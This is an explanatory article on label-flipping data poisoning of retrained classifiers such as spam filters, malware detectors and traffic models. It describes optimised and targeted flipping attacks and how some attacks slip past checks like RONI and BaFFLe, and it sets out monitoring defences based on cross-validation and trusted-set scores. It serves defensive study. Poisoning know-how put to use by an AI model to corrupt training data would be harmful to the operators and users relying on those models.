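# Detecting label-flipping poisoning by monitoring performance across retraining rounds

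## Label flipping in models that are retrained repeatedly

Label flipping is an attack on machine learning in which someone changes the labels of training examples but leaves the examples unchanged. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. The words, sender and links of an email are its features, and the mark is its label. If an attacker marks a thousand scam emails "not spam", a filter that learns from those labels will let more scams through. Label flipping is one kind of data poisoning, which means tampering with the data from which a model learns. Other kinds alter the features or add invented examples. A survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), notes that flipping helps the attacker because the examples contain no odd-looking artefacts that might alert the victim.

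Many models need regular updating. Spammers change their wording and malware authors rewrite their code, so the operator of a filter keeps retraining it on newly labelled examples. Each update is a retraining round, and the new examples used in it are a batch. Every batch gives an attacker another chance to insert wrong labels. But the operator can also compare the model's score with its scores from earlier rounds, and has reason to inspect a new batch if the score shifts suddenly after it is added.

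### Random, optimised and targeted flips

In the simplest attack, the attacker picks examples at random and gives each one a wrong label. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured how this affects three common classifiers on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained each classifier on 8,000 images, flipped 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the labels, retrained it, and tested every version on 2,000 correctly labelled images. The table gives the percentage of test images that each version classified correctly.

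| Classifier | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00 | 81.25 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
| Random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |

The first two classifiers separate the digits with flat boundaries, which wrong labels shift. The random forest's score hardly changed, presumably because the forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees, and a given wrong label misleads only a few of them. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder collection of clothing images, the forest lost 0.7 points with 5 per cent of the labels flipped and only 0.2 points with 20 per cent, so random variation at that scale is larger than the effect of the flips. The same number of flips can therefore change one model's score substantially without visibly changing another's.

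An attacker who knows the model can choose label flips that do more damage than random ones. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) looked for the worst possible set of flips against support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest gap they can find. Finding the exact set takes too much computation, so they used approximations. One of these builds up a set of flips step by step, keeping the changes that raise the error most. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, their methods raised the error rate to almost 50 per cent, which is no better than random guessing between two classes, while random flips raised it to hardly 30 per cent.

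El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, designed an attack on models that learn in many small steps. Each step follows a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the model. At each step, the attacker calculates how much flipping each label they can change would alter that direction, then flips the labels with the largest effect. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, this generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips. Both this experiment and that of Xiao and colleagues assume a very well-informed attacker. Xiao and colleagues' attacker can see all the training data and knows how the classifier works, while El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's can read the model's parameters throughout training. Few outsiders would have either kind of access, although El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that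 an outsider could train a stand-in model and use it to choose which labels to flip, probably with less effect.

Label flipping can also target a single class. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) used about 9,600 recordings of Melbourne traffic, which a small neural network sorts into six kinds of vehicle. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, which is 0.5 per cent of all the data but about 26 per cent of the trucks in the training set. Across three training runs, the network classified 95.7 per cent of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent. Trucks make up only 2.7 per cent of the recordings, so misclassifying every truck lowers overall accuracy by at most 2.7 points, provided the network does no worse on the other vehicles.

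It is still odd that overall accuracy did not change at all. If the clean network had recognised most trucks, the attack should have lowered its accuracy by more than two points. Either the network was already poor at recognising trucks or it improved on something else, but Dahme does not report its accuracy on trucks before the attack.

An attacker can target a group of examples that share some features, such as loan applicants from one region, rather than a whole class. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), such an attack requires a small number of poisoned examples, in proportion to the size of the group, and very little knowledge of the model.

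### How long a flipped label keeps acting

How long the harm lasts depends on how the operator updates the model. Some operators retrain it on the whole pool of old and new data. A flipped label then stays in the training data for every later round until someone removes it, though it carries less weight as the pool grows. Suppose an operator adds a batch of 1,000 examples, 200 of them flipped, to a pool of 9,000 clean ones. The flips are 20 per cent of the batch but only 2 per cent of the combined pool. After ten more clean batches of the same size, they are 1 per cent.

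Training from scratch can take more computing power than an operator has. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cina, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) describes a less demanding alternative, fine-tuning, in which the operator trains an existing model a little further on a smaller set of data. If that set contains only the new batch, a flipped label is used in only one round. Its effect on the model's parameters remains after that round, but later training may overwrite it.

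Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, measured how quickly a network forgets wrong labels when it is trained further on other data. They divided a set of images in two, gave 10 per cent of the examples in each half a random wrong label, and trained a network until it reproduced every label in the first half, including the wrong ones. Then they continued training on the second half alone. The network soon stopped reproducing the wrong labels from the first half, but it never forgot a large share of the correct ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the network forgot the wrong label first in about 94 per cent of random pairs of one wrong and one correct label, so the time to forgetting was a good guide to which labels were wrong.

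That is encouraging for operators who train on the batch alone, but the conditions were favourable, because the second half came from the same source as the first and nine in ten of its labels were correct. Maini and colleagues also found that networks are slow to forget correctly labelled examples from rare groups. Networks might be slow to forget flipped labels in a rare group for the same reason, since later batches contain little that contradicts them. Their experiments do not settle this, because in the simulation where they controlled both group rarity and mislabelling, they mislabelled only examples from common groups.

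Neural networks trained only on new data tend to lose what they learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is a replay buffer, in which the operator stores some past examples to mix into later training (Liu and Ditzler, 2023). A flipped label in the buffer affects training again each time its example is drawn, until a newer example replaces it. How long it stays depends on the replacement rule. If each round replaces a random tenth of the buffer, a flipped label stays for about ten rounds on average and has slightly less than an even chance of still being there after seven. An attacker can also cause forgetting deliberately. Liu and Ditzler found in *PACOL* that mislabelled examples of an earlier task, slipped into later training data, make a network forget that task.

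### Who can change the labels

In some systems, an attacker needs only an ordinary user account to flip labels. Xiao and colleagues give the examples of spam filters that learn from users' reports and PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that can ask the people who submit files to check its verdicts. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi list other possible attackers where labelling is paid: crowd workers, employees of a data supplier who can edit the label fields, and intruders who tamper with the annotation software. In medicine, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) includes radiology technicians and records staff among the possible insiders, though its attack scenarios are hypothetical.

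Labels can also come from another company. Cina and colleagues note that developers of malware detectors download labels from services such as VirusTotal. Someone who corrupted such a feed could alter every label in a batch.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi varied the share of examples their attacker could choose from while holding the total number of flips fixed. Wider access was often more damaging, because a larger selection contains more labels worth flipping. By that reasoning, an intruder in a labelling feed who changes one label in twenty is more dangerous than an annotator who handles a twentieth of the data and mislabels all of it.

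Spammers have tried label flipping on Gmail. Bursztein, who helped defend the service, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to throw off the filter. At least four large attempts took place between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

*The War Against Spam*, a 2007 workshop paper by three Google engineers, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains why attackers would expect this to work. It describes how clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons fed into each sender's reputation score and into the rules that the filter learned. It adds that many users hardly ever open their spam folder to rescue a legitimate email. Honest "not spam" clicks were therefore scarce, so an organised group could supply a large share of all "not spam" clicks. Google may well have changed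 the system in the ten years between the paper and the attacks. Bursztein does not say how many labels the spammers changed or whether the filter got worse, so the case is good evidence that attackers try this but doesn't show how often they succeed.

### From a score to an alarm

To notice a bad batch, the operator needs to score the model on examples it wasn't trained on, because a model can memorise its training examples and score misleadingly well on them. Cross-validation does this without permanently setting any data aside. In k-fold cross-validation, the operator divides the data into k equal parts, often five or ten, trains a model on all but one of them, and scores it on the part left out. The operator repeats this until every part has been left out once. The average of the k results is the cross-validation score.

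The left-out part carries whatever labels the data carry, flipped or not. A flipped label can thus lower the score in two ways: it misleads the model during training, and it counts a correct answer as a mistake during testing. The random forest in the table shows how different the two effects can be. With a fifth of its training labels flipped, it still recognised 94 per cent of the digits in a correctly labelled test. Against labels of which a fifth are wrong, a forest that good would score only about 75 per cent, because nearly every flipped example would count against it. (The second figure is arithmetic. Khan and Abusaqer scored their models on correct labels only.)

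After each round, the operator compares the new score with a baseline, which may be the previous score or a longer record of scores, and decides whether to raise an alarm. A false alarm is an alarm in an unpoisoned round. It takes up staff time and can hold back useful new data. A missed detection is a poisoned round with no alarm, and it puts a damaged model into service. The false alarm rate is the share of unpoisoned rounds with an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of poisoned rounds with one.

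Both rates depend on the threshold, the size of shift that sets off the alarm. With a threshold of three points on the correctly labelled test, the operator of the logistic regression model in the table would have detected the flipping of 10 per cent of labels, which lowered the score by 4.15 points, but missed the flipping of 5 per cent, which lowered it by 2.4. A threshold of two points would have caught both, but chance dips in the score would also set off the alarm more often. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, an operator who retrains a model every week would get two or three false alarms in a year without any attack.

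Comparing training rounds can reveal poisoning because a batch with flipped labels should change at least one score. If the flips harm the model, its accuracy on correctly labelled data falls. NIST considers attacks that degrade a whole model usually detectable through standard measures such as accuracy. If the model withstands the flips, as the random forest did, labels that contradict the rest of the data should still lower the cross-validation score. Bursztein advises operators to compare each newly trained classifier with its predecessor. In 2024, Yasarathna and colleagues tried a version of this on a small scale, treating a shift in cross-validation scores between rounds as the sign of an attack.

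## Comparing cross-validation scores between retraining rounds

Yasarathna, Munasinghe and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-validation for detecting label poisoning attacks*, studied two kinds of poisoning attack on random forests. They report in their abstract that watching for significant changes in performance at each retraining detected and mitigated label poisoning in their experiments. The abstract does not name the two attacks, define a significant change, or give a detection rate or false alarm rate. It therefore supports only the claim that the check worked in its inventors' own trials on one type of model. Operators have to work out separately how large a change should raise an alarm.

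Later that year, Yasarathna and Le-Khac (2024), in *Advancing Security in SDN-IoT Networks*, extended the check to neural networks that detect unusual traffic among connected devices. That abstract has no figures either. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on the same kind of system, Yasarathna and Le-Khac (2025) rated thirteen types of defence, but not cross-validation monitoring. They found that poisoning lowered the accuracy of a neural network trained on three network traffic datasets by 1.87, 2.60 and 5.35 points. But they class the attack as a manipulation of input data, so the drops may be a poor guide to label flipping.

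Monitoring accuracy on held-out data is the most basic defence against poisoning, as *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) notes, but the held-out data may be poisoned too. In cross-validation they certainly will be if the batch is, because the held-out folds come from the same data. This is useful for detecting random flips.

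### Running the comparison

An operator could carry out the check like this:

1. Fix the type of model, its settings, the features and the number of parts, or folds, into which cross-validation divides the data. Use the same ones in every round.
2. Record a baseline. Cross-validate on batches from rounds that there is good reason to think were unpoisoned, and save the score of each batch.
3. When a new batch arrives, keep it out of the live model's training data. Cross-validate with the fixed settings and calculate the score on the new examples alone.
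4. Compare this score with the scores of earlier batches.
5. If the shift is smaller than the threshold, accept the batch, retrain the model and add the new score to the record. If it is larger, hold the batch and leave the old model in service. Keep the score out of the baseline until someone has explained the shift.

The first step matters because cross-validation scores change for many reasons unrelated to the labels. A different random split of the same data changes the score slightly, as does a new setting or an extra feature. If the operator changes the model in the same round as the data, a fall in the score could come from either. When the model has to change, the operator can rerun the new version on old batches to build a fresh baseline.

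The operator can easily keep folds fixed by calculating each example's fold from its ID number, so that old examples keep their folds as the pool grows. Copies of the same example should share a fold, or the model will be tested on examples it was trained on.

The fifth step protects the baseline. Suppose a poisoned batch scores 77 per cent when earlier batches scored 95. If 77 is recorded as the latest normal score, an equally poisoned batch in the next round will show no shift.

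### Why flipped labels lower the score

Suppose a model sorts emails into spam and not spam, and someone has flipped a random share *r* of the labels. The cross-validation score is the share of held-out emails for which the model's answer matches the recorded label. Let *a* be the probability that the model's answer matches the correct label.

An email with an untouched label counts as a match when the model is right, which has probability *a*. An email with a flipped label counts as a match only when the model is wrong, which has probability 1 − *a*. The first kind makes up a share 1 − *r* of the data and the second a share *r*, so:

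score = (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*(1 − *a*) = *a* − *r*(2*a* − 1)

Flipping 20 per cent of the labels lowers the cross-validation score from 95 to 77 per cent, even if the flips don't harm the model and *a* stays at 0.95.

Harm to the model lowers the score further, but by less than it lowers *a*. If *a* falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the score drops only three more points, to 74 per cent, because some of the model's new errors happen to agree with flipped labels.

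The signal is weaker when the model was poor to begin with. Flipping a fifth of the labels lowers the score of a model that is right 70 per cent of the time by 8 points. It does not change the score of a model that guesses at random between two classes, because a random answer matches a flipped label as often as a correct one.

In practice the operator doesn't know *a*, because even honest labels contain errors. The baseline score can take its place. A random flip turns a match into a mismatch and a mismatch into a match, whatever the reason for either, so the formula works equally well with the old score instead of *a*. The operator can also turn it round to estimate how many labels someone has flipped:

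estimated share flipped = (old score − new score) ÷ (2 × old score − 1)

A fall in accuracy from 95 to 77 per cent gives an estimated 0.18 ÷ 0.90, or 20 per cent, of labels flipped. This estimate is rough because it depends on flipped labels in the held-out folds having caused the whole fall. It is too high if the model has also become worse, and meaningless if the fall had some other cause.

If the attacker flips labels in only one direction, for instance from spam to not spam, the drop in score still depends on the flipped share of all emails, but *a* is now the model's accuracy on the class under attack. With many classes, a flipped label seldom matches one of the model's wrong predictions, so the score is close to (1 − *r*)*a*.

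All of this assumes that the flips are random. If an attacker gives similar emails the same wrong label, the model may learn to reproduce the flips, and the cross-validation score may then hardly fall.

### Scoring the new batch separately

Suppose an operator has 90,000 old examples with clean labels and receives a batch of 10,000 in which someone has flipped 2,000 labels at random. The model is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the flips.

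The model answers about 1,900 of the 2,000 flipped examples correctly, and each of those answers now counts as a mistake. It gets the other 100 wrong, and the flips make those answers count as correct. The net loss of 1,800 correct answers lowers the score on the pool of 100,000 examples by 1.8 points, from 95 to 93.2 per cent, and the score on the batch of 10,000 by 18 points, to 77 per cent.

An operator could easily attribute a 1.8-point fall to chance or a slight change in the incoming data, but an 18-point fall is hard to overlook. The difference also grows as old examples accumulate. Once the operator has 990,000 of them, the same batch would lower the pooled score by only 0.18 points.

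There is a cost, since a score averaged over fewer examples varies more by chance. With a tenth as many examples, the random variation is about three times as large. But the effect of the flips is ten times as large, so the operator still gains by scoring the batch separately. (How large a fall has to be before it counts as significant depends on the number of examples and on how much honest batches differ.)

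The operator can get a separate score in two ways. The one that takes less computing is to cross-validate on the batch alone. With five folds, each model in the example trains on 8,000 examples, and all five together take less than half the computing of one ordinary retraining, provided training time grows in proportion to the data. However, the models learn from few examples, and a fifth of those have wrong labels. A small batch can also score badly because it is small, so the operator should compare it with earlier batches of similar size.

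The other way is to cross-validate on the whole pool but average the results for the new examples separately. Each model learns from old and new data together, and only about 2 per cent of its training labels are wrong. This takes roughly four times as much computing as an ordinary retraining. It also offers some protection against an attacker who consistently mislabels one kind of email. A model trained on the batch alone might learn the attacker's rule, but the pool also contains old emails of the same kind with the correct label. This is probably the better choice if the operator has enough computing power.

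### How far trees and forests degrade

The calculations above assumed the model's accuracy stayed constant. How much it falls depends on the learner, the method that turns training data into a model.

In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues compared six machine-learning algorithms on four network-security datasets. They randomly flipped between 5 and 25 per cent of the training labels. Flipping 15 per cent in one dataset, UNSW-NB15, reduced the accuracy of a single decision tree by 15.04 per cent and that of a random forest by 8.5 per cent.

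A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of tests to its features. Unless its growth is limited, the tree can keep adding tests until it isolates a single mislabelled example, and it will then misclassify new examples that resemble that one. In a forest, the other trees can outvote the tree that made this error.

Their tests of another learner show the same effect of voting. The nearest-neighbours method gives an example the most common label among the training examples most like it. On BotDroid, a small malware collection, Paracha and colleagues varied the number of neighbours that vote:

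| Labels flipped | Accuracy with 3 neighbours (%) | Accuracy with 15 neighbours (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.54 | 96.68 |
| 10% | 95.94 | 96.68 |
| 15% | 83.78 | 94.47 |
| 25% | 69.28 | 88.69 |

This is another reason to keep the settings fixed between rounds. An operator who picks the best number of neighbours for each batch would tend to pick a larger number for a poisoned batch, which would hide part of the damage.

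Some of these losses are larger than independent label flipping would predict. If an attacker flips a quarter of the labels independently, at least two of any three neighbours will have wrong labels about 16 per cent of the time, so a nearly perfect classifier with three neighbours should lose about 16 points. On CIC-IDS-2017, the largest of the four collections, it lost 26. With 15 per cent of labels flipped, it lost 11 points instead of the expected 6 or so, while with 10 per cent flipped, the loss was close to expected. Perhaps the experiment flipped more labels than intended at the higher rates. The comparison between learners is probably more reliable than the individual figures.

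Even the ranking of learners varies with the attack. In *Outlier Oriented Poisoning Attack* (2025), a later paper from the same university, the attacker chose which labels to change in multiclass data. Decision trees were the most resilient, with a loss of 12.28 per cent, followed by random forests, with a loss of 17.52 per cent.

Results differ widely even among random forests. Khan and Abusaqer's forest lost less than one point on handwritten digits with a fifth of the labels flipped. *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (2023) tested eight malware detectors, including a random forest whose accuracy fell from 96.54 to 72.8 per cent with no more than a fifth of the labels flipped. The number of classes may explain some of the gap. Random flips among ten digits are spread over nine wrong labels, so no single one gets many votes, whereas every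 flip in a malware detector supports the same wrong label. *Outlier Oriented Poisoning Attack* also found smaller losses in data with more classes.

Combining trees does not in itself protect against label flipping. AdaBoost trains its trees one after another and gives extra weight to the examples that earlier trees got wrong, which will include many with flipped labels. Of the three learners that combine trees in *A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label Flipping Attacks* (2025), AdaBoost was the most vulnerable. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, fell to 0.62 when the attacker chose the flips strategically.

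### Robust learners and the cross-validation score

Random label flips should lower the cross-validation score even of a learner that withstands them, and the drop can be estimated from an experiment with groups of forests.

Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, divided the training data into separate sets of equal size, trained one random forest on each and let the forests vote. They tried groups of 3 to 21 forests, flipped 10 to 35 per cent of the training labels, and measured accuracy on held-out test data with correct labels. All their data had two classes.

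The table gives their results for a single forest and for 21 forests on three of their four collections, with a fifth of the training labels flipped. The last column applies the formula to their accuracy figures to give the score each model would get if a fifth of the test labels were flipped as well, as they are in cross-validation on a poisoned batch.

| Data | Model | Accuracy, no flips (%) | Accuracy, 20% flipped (%) | Calculated score against flipped labels (%) |
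| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk molecules | 1 forest | 91.9 | 84.3 | 70.6 |
| Musk molecules | 21 forests | 88.2 | 87.5 | 72.5 |
| Android malware | 1 forest | 98.8 | 92.2 | 75.3 |
| Android malware | 21 forests | 97.1 | 97.3 | 78.4 |
| Spam | 1 forest | 94.9 | 88.8 | 73.3 |
| Spam | 21 forests | 90.1 | 90.9 | 74.6 |

On correct labels, the single forests lost 6 to 8 points, while the groups of 21 changed by less than one point and in two cases improved slightly. An operator who tested a group of 21 on correct labels would have seen no sign of the attack, but the group's calculated cross-validation score falls by 15.5 to 18.7 points. The single forest's score has a larger fall of 21 to 24 points because the model itself has become worse, but either fall would be easy to notice.

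A robust learner therefore limits the damage, while random flips still show up in the cross-validation scores. The two defences work well together because a robust model loses less accuracy if the threshold is too high and the operator accepts a poisoned batch. With 35 per cent of the malware labels flipped, the single forest's accuracy fell to 76.3 per cent, while the group of 21 reached 96.2 per cent.

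Training each of the 21 forests on less than a twentieth of the data made the group more robust in these experiments, but without any flips it was 1.7 to 4.8 points less accurate than a single forest. On spam, the single forest was still more accurate when 10 per cent of the labels were flipped. Smaller groups were often a better compromise. Three forests reached 93.4 per cent on clean spam data and 91.8 per cent with a fifth of the labels flipped, which beat both the single forest and the group of 21 at that rate. The loss from dividing the data was smallest on the malware collection, which had by far the most training examples, so an operator with a large pool can probably use more forests without losing much accuracy.

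The check would be less reliable on the fourth collection, medical data on diabetic eye disease, where a single forest was only 69.9 per cent accurate even without flips. By the formula, flipping a fifth of the labels in a batch would lower the forest's score by about 8 points if its accuracy didn't change. The whole collection has only 1,080 examples after balancing, so chance variation would also be much larger than in a batch of 10,000.

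Other ways of making a learner robust can interfere with the check. In a doctoral thesis, Paracha (2026) combines cleaning of suspect training data with training that prepares the model for manipulated examples. Learners including decision trees and random forests stayed above 90 per cent accuracy under three poisoning attacks. But if cleaning removes or corrects flipped labels before cross-validation, the score will no longer fall. Calculating the score on the labels as they arrived, before cleaning the batch, avoids this problem.

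## Checking each new model against trusted labels

Cross-validation measures how well a model agrees with the recorded labels, even if those labels are wrong. To find out whether a batch has made the model worse, the operator also needs a trusted set of examples with independently verified labels, kept out of training. The two scores can move in opposite directions. If the model learns flipped labels, its cross-validation score can rise while its accuracy on the trusted set falls. If it ignores them, its cross-validation score can fall even though it is no less accurate on the trusted set.

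### Batch score and trusted score

Suppose an operator continues training a spam filter on a batch of 10,000 emails in which someone has flipped 2,000 labels. The operator cross-validates on the batch, then scores the updated filter on a trusted set with the same mix of emails. Without the flips, both scores would be 95 per cent.

If the attacker chose the 2,000 emails at random, the flips contain no pattern for the filter to learn and may well leave its predictions unchanged. In that case, the filter still classifies 95 per cent of the trusted set correctly, but the batch score falls to 77 per cent, by the formula in the previous section.

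Now suppose the 2,000 emails are all fake parcel-delivery notices, which the attacker has marked "not spam". They resemble one another, so the filter learns to let them through. If it reproduces these labels as reliably as the others, the batch score stays at 95 per cent. On the trusted set, the filter correctly classifies 95 per cent of the other emails but only 5 per cent of the delivery notices. Its trusted score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 5, or 77 per cent, so the two scores have swapped.

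Few real attacks would fit either case exactly. A filter may learn only some of the flips, particularly if the operator retrains it on the whole pool. But the operator can still use the two scores together to narrow down what has happened. In the table, "high" means close to the baseline.

| Batch score | Trusted score | What an attacker may have done | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
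| High | High | Nothing, or flipped too few labels to affect either score | An ordinary batch |
| Low | High | Flipped scattered labels, which the model withstood | Careless labelling, or new kinds of example that the trusted set lacks |
| High | Low | Flipped the labels of similar examples, which the model learned | Concept drift that has made the trusted labels out of date |
| Low | Low | Flipped enough labels, or the right ones, to damage the model | A fault in the features or the training code |

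A high trusted score does not justify accepting a batch with a low batch score. The flips may not have hurt the model this round, but accepting the batch would leave the wrong labels in the pool.

Concept drift can produce the same high batch score and low trusted score as an attack on similar examples. If a company decides that newsletters no longer count as spam, a filter that learns the new rule will disagree with the old trusted labels. Someone has to look at the disputed emails to find out whether the cause is drift or an attack.

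A small simulation in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed how untrusted labels can make a better model look worse. The researchers mixed 200 legitimate examples with tight clusters of mislabelled ones, trained a model on half of the data and scored it on the other half. Removing the mislabelled examples from the training half moved the model's class boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to its true position at 0. Yet the score fell from 82 to 78 per cent, because the improved model's predictions did not match the wrong labels that remained in the other half.

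### Training with and without the batch

A fall in the trusted score since the last round may be due to a change in settings or software rather than the new batch. A better-controlled comparison is to train one model with the batch and another without it, keep everything else the same, and score both on the trusted set. The difference between their scores is an estimate of the batch's effect.

If the operator retrains on the whole pool and has changed nothing else since the last round, the model already in service can act as the version without the batch, which saves training a second model. But neural networks also vary with their random starting values, so it is worth training each version several times and comparing the averages. Both versions classify the same examples, so the operator can use a paired test, a statistical test based only on the examples on which they differ.

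The comparison goes back to a defence for spam filters called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). RONI tests one email at a time:

1. Draw 20 emails from the pool for training and 50 for testing.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the email under test.
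3. Count how many more of the 50 test emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with new samples, five times in all, and reject the email if it does too much harm on average.

The small training sample makes the effect of a single email visible. In a pool of 100,000, one more email would change almost nothing.

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on dictionary attacks, in which a spammer sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. A filter that learns to associate those words with spam starts to block legitimate mail. RONI caught every attack email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam emails. On average, adding an attack email made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more of the roughly 25 legitimate emails in the test sample, while adding an ordinary spam email made it misjudge at most 4.4 more. RONI failed against focused attacks, which use only the words likely to occur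 in one particular future email, because the test samples contained nothing similar enough to that email to reveal the damage.

By 2010 the group had a version that set the threshold based on how a sample of ordinary emails affected the filter. It still caught every dictionary attack, but it rejected about 3 per cent of normal mail and caught at most a quarter of the focused attack emails. It also made training about a hundred times slower, because the filter had to train several times for each email.

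The emails in these attacks were all spam and correctly labeled as spam, so the results provide little evidence about how often RONI would detect flipped labels.

Later work found other weaknesses. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) criticises RONI as sample-inefficient, meaning it needs many training runs for the information it provides. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tested RONI on models that predict numbers instead of classes. Against a strong attack, it sometimes left the model worse than no defence. The same paper points out that RONI's test sample may contain bad examples, since it comes from the pool.

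Testing many examples together makes the effect easier to see and takes far fewer training runs. Baracaldo and colleagues did this with data from networked devices. They grouped the training examples by source device, trained a model with and without each group, and scored both models on trusted examples. This is very close to testing a batch, except that their groups came from different devices instead of different retraining rounds.

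In one experiment, 200 of 1,000 training examples came from compromised devices and had flipped labels and altered features. The method needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence. With 280, the final model was almost as accurate as one trained only on legitimate data. An improved version of RONI did poorly even with larger trusted sets.

The method rejected a device's data whenever the model scored even slightly higher without them. Chance alone will often produce such a small difference. With 50 examples per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, the defence lowered accuracy from 85.8 to 83.4 per cent, presumably by throwing out honest data. An operator should therefore reject a batch only if the difference exceeds a threshold.

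The comparison also depends on a reasonably clean training pool. In tests with 100 examples per device, the method stopped helping once half the devices were compromised, because both models then learned mostly from poisoned data. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training a model on verified examples alone and then adding the suspect data. This would require verified examples beyond those in the trusted set.

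### Scores for classes and individual examples

An average over the whole trusted set can hide serious harm to a small part of it. In Dahme's traffic experiment, overall accuracy did not change, but accuracy on trucks was at most about 4 per cent, so checking trucks separately would have revealed the problem. In the spam example, the trusted score fell by 18 points because delivery scams made up a fifth of the emails. If they had made up only 2 per cent, the score would have fallen by 1.8 points.

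*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) compares successive models class by class. It is a check for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send a central server only their changes to the model. A malicious device can send changes that teach the shared model a wrong answer.

For each class, BaFFLe calculates how often the model misses examples of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it. Relabeling trucks as cars in the training data would raise the error rate for missed trucks and the rate for examples wrongly classified as cars. BaFFLe then measures how much each error rate has changed since the last accepted model, which gives 20 changes for ten classes. It raises an alarm if the whole set of changes is unusually far from those of recent rounds.

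Andreina and colleagues tried this on handwritten characters, with an attacker who made the model mistake one whole class for another. They poisoned three rounds in each of five runs. BaFFLe detected all 15 attacks when it used a record of 20 earlier rounds, but none when it used a record of 10. With only 15 attacks, a check that misses one in ten would still have about a one in five chance of catching them all. The attacker also replaced the shared model outright instead of only supplying wrong labels, which probably made the change more abrupt than it would be in ordinary retraining.

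The false alarm rate depended on who checked the model. An operator with a single trusted set is much like a server that checks the model alone. On handwriting, with a record of 20 rounds, the server's false alarm rate rose from 0 to 18 per cent as its share of the data shrank. On small photographs, where the attack taught the model to mistake certain cars for birds, the rate was between 11 and 19 per cent. When Andreina and colleagues had ten devices each check the model on its own data and required five votes for an alarm, the rate fell to 0 on handwriting and 2 to 3 per cent on photographs.

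Checking more scores raises the chance of a false alarm. If an operator monitors 20 independent error rates, each with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, about 18 per cent of unpoisoned rounds will raise at least one alarm. Scores for rare classes also vary a lot by chance. With 30 trucks in the trusted set, misclassifying one more truck changes the score by more than three percentage points.

Even a score for one class can hide harm, because improvements and new mistakes can cancel out. Suppose the old and new filters each get 100 of 2,000 trusted emails wrong. They may have made the same 100 mistakes, or the new filter may have corrected 40 old ones and made 40 new ones. If most of the new mistakes are delivery scams, the operator should check the labels on such emails in the latest batch.

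Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, counted new mistakes of this kind. They call them negative flips, a term that refers to changes in the model's answers, not flipped labels. The fall in accuracy equals the rate of new mistakes minus the rate of corrections, so accuracy can stay the same with any number of new mistakes if the model corrects equally many old ones.

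In one study, researchers updated malware detectors every three months on 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019, without any poisoning. At each update, a detector trained further on only the newest apps began to miss malware that the previous version had caught. These new misses averaged 3.17 per cent of the malware. Training on all the data so far reduced this to 1.16 per cent. New mistakes are thus normal in unpoisoned rounds, and their usual number depends on how the operator updates the model, so the operator needs a baseline for this count as well.

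Ghiani and colleagues also tried penalising the new model for departing from the old model's answers, especially where the old model had been right. With one training method, this lowered the rate of new mistakes on malware from 3.40 to 1.19 per cent. A poisoned batch might be easier to spot if ordinary rounds produce fewer new mistakes. However, the penalty may make the model slower to learn about new threats. On a second collection of apps, adding the penalty to the same method lowered the share of malware detected from 85.0 to 81.2 per cent.

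The operator doesn't need labels to count how many predictions differ between the old and new models. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that tests each new model against rules set in advance, such as a rule that it may change at most 10 per cent of the old model's predictions. This detects a sudden change in behaviour but not whether the change is for better or worse.

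### Collecting and checking the trusted set

A sensible first step is to have people outside the normal labelling process label a random sample of incoming examples. For instance, if users' spam reports supply the training labels, the operator's own staff could label the sampled emails. Rare classes may need extra examples to give usable scores.

The operator should also keep the trusted set secret, because an attacker who knew its contents could try to do damage the set would not reveal. Andreina and colleagues tested attackers who adjusted their changes to pass BaFFLe's check on the attackers' own data. In two of three settings, a third of these attacks got past the server when it checked alone, but none got past the server and devices voting together.

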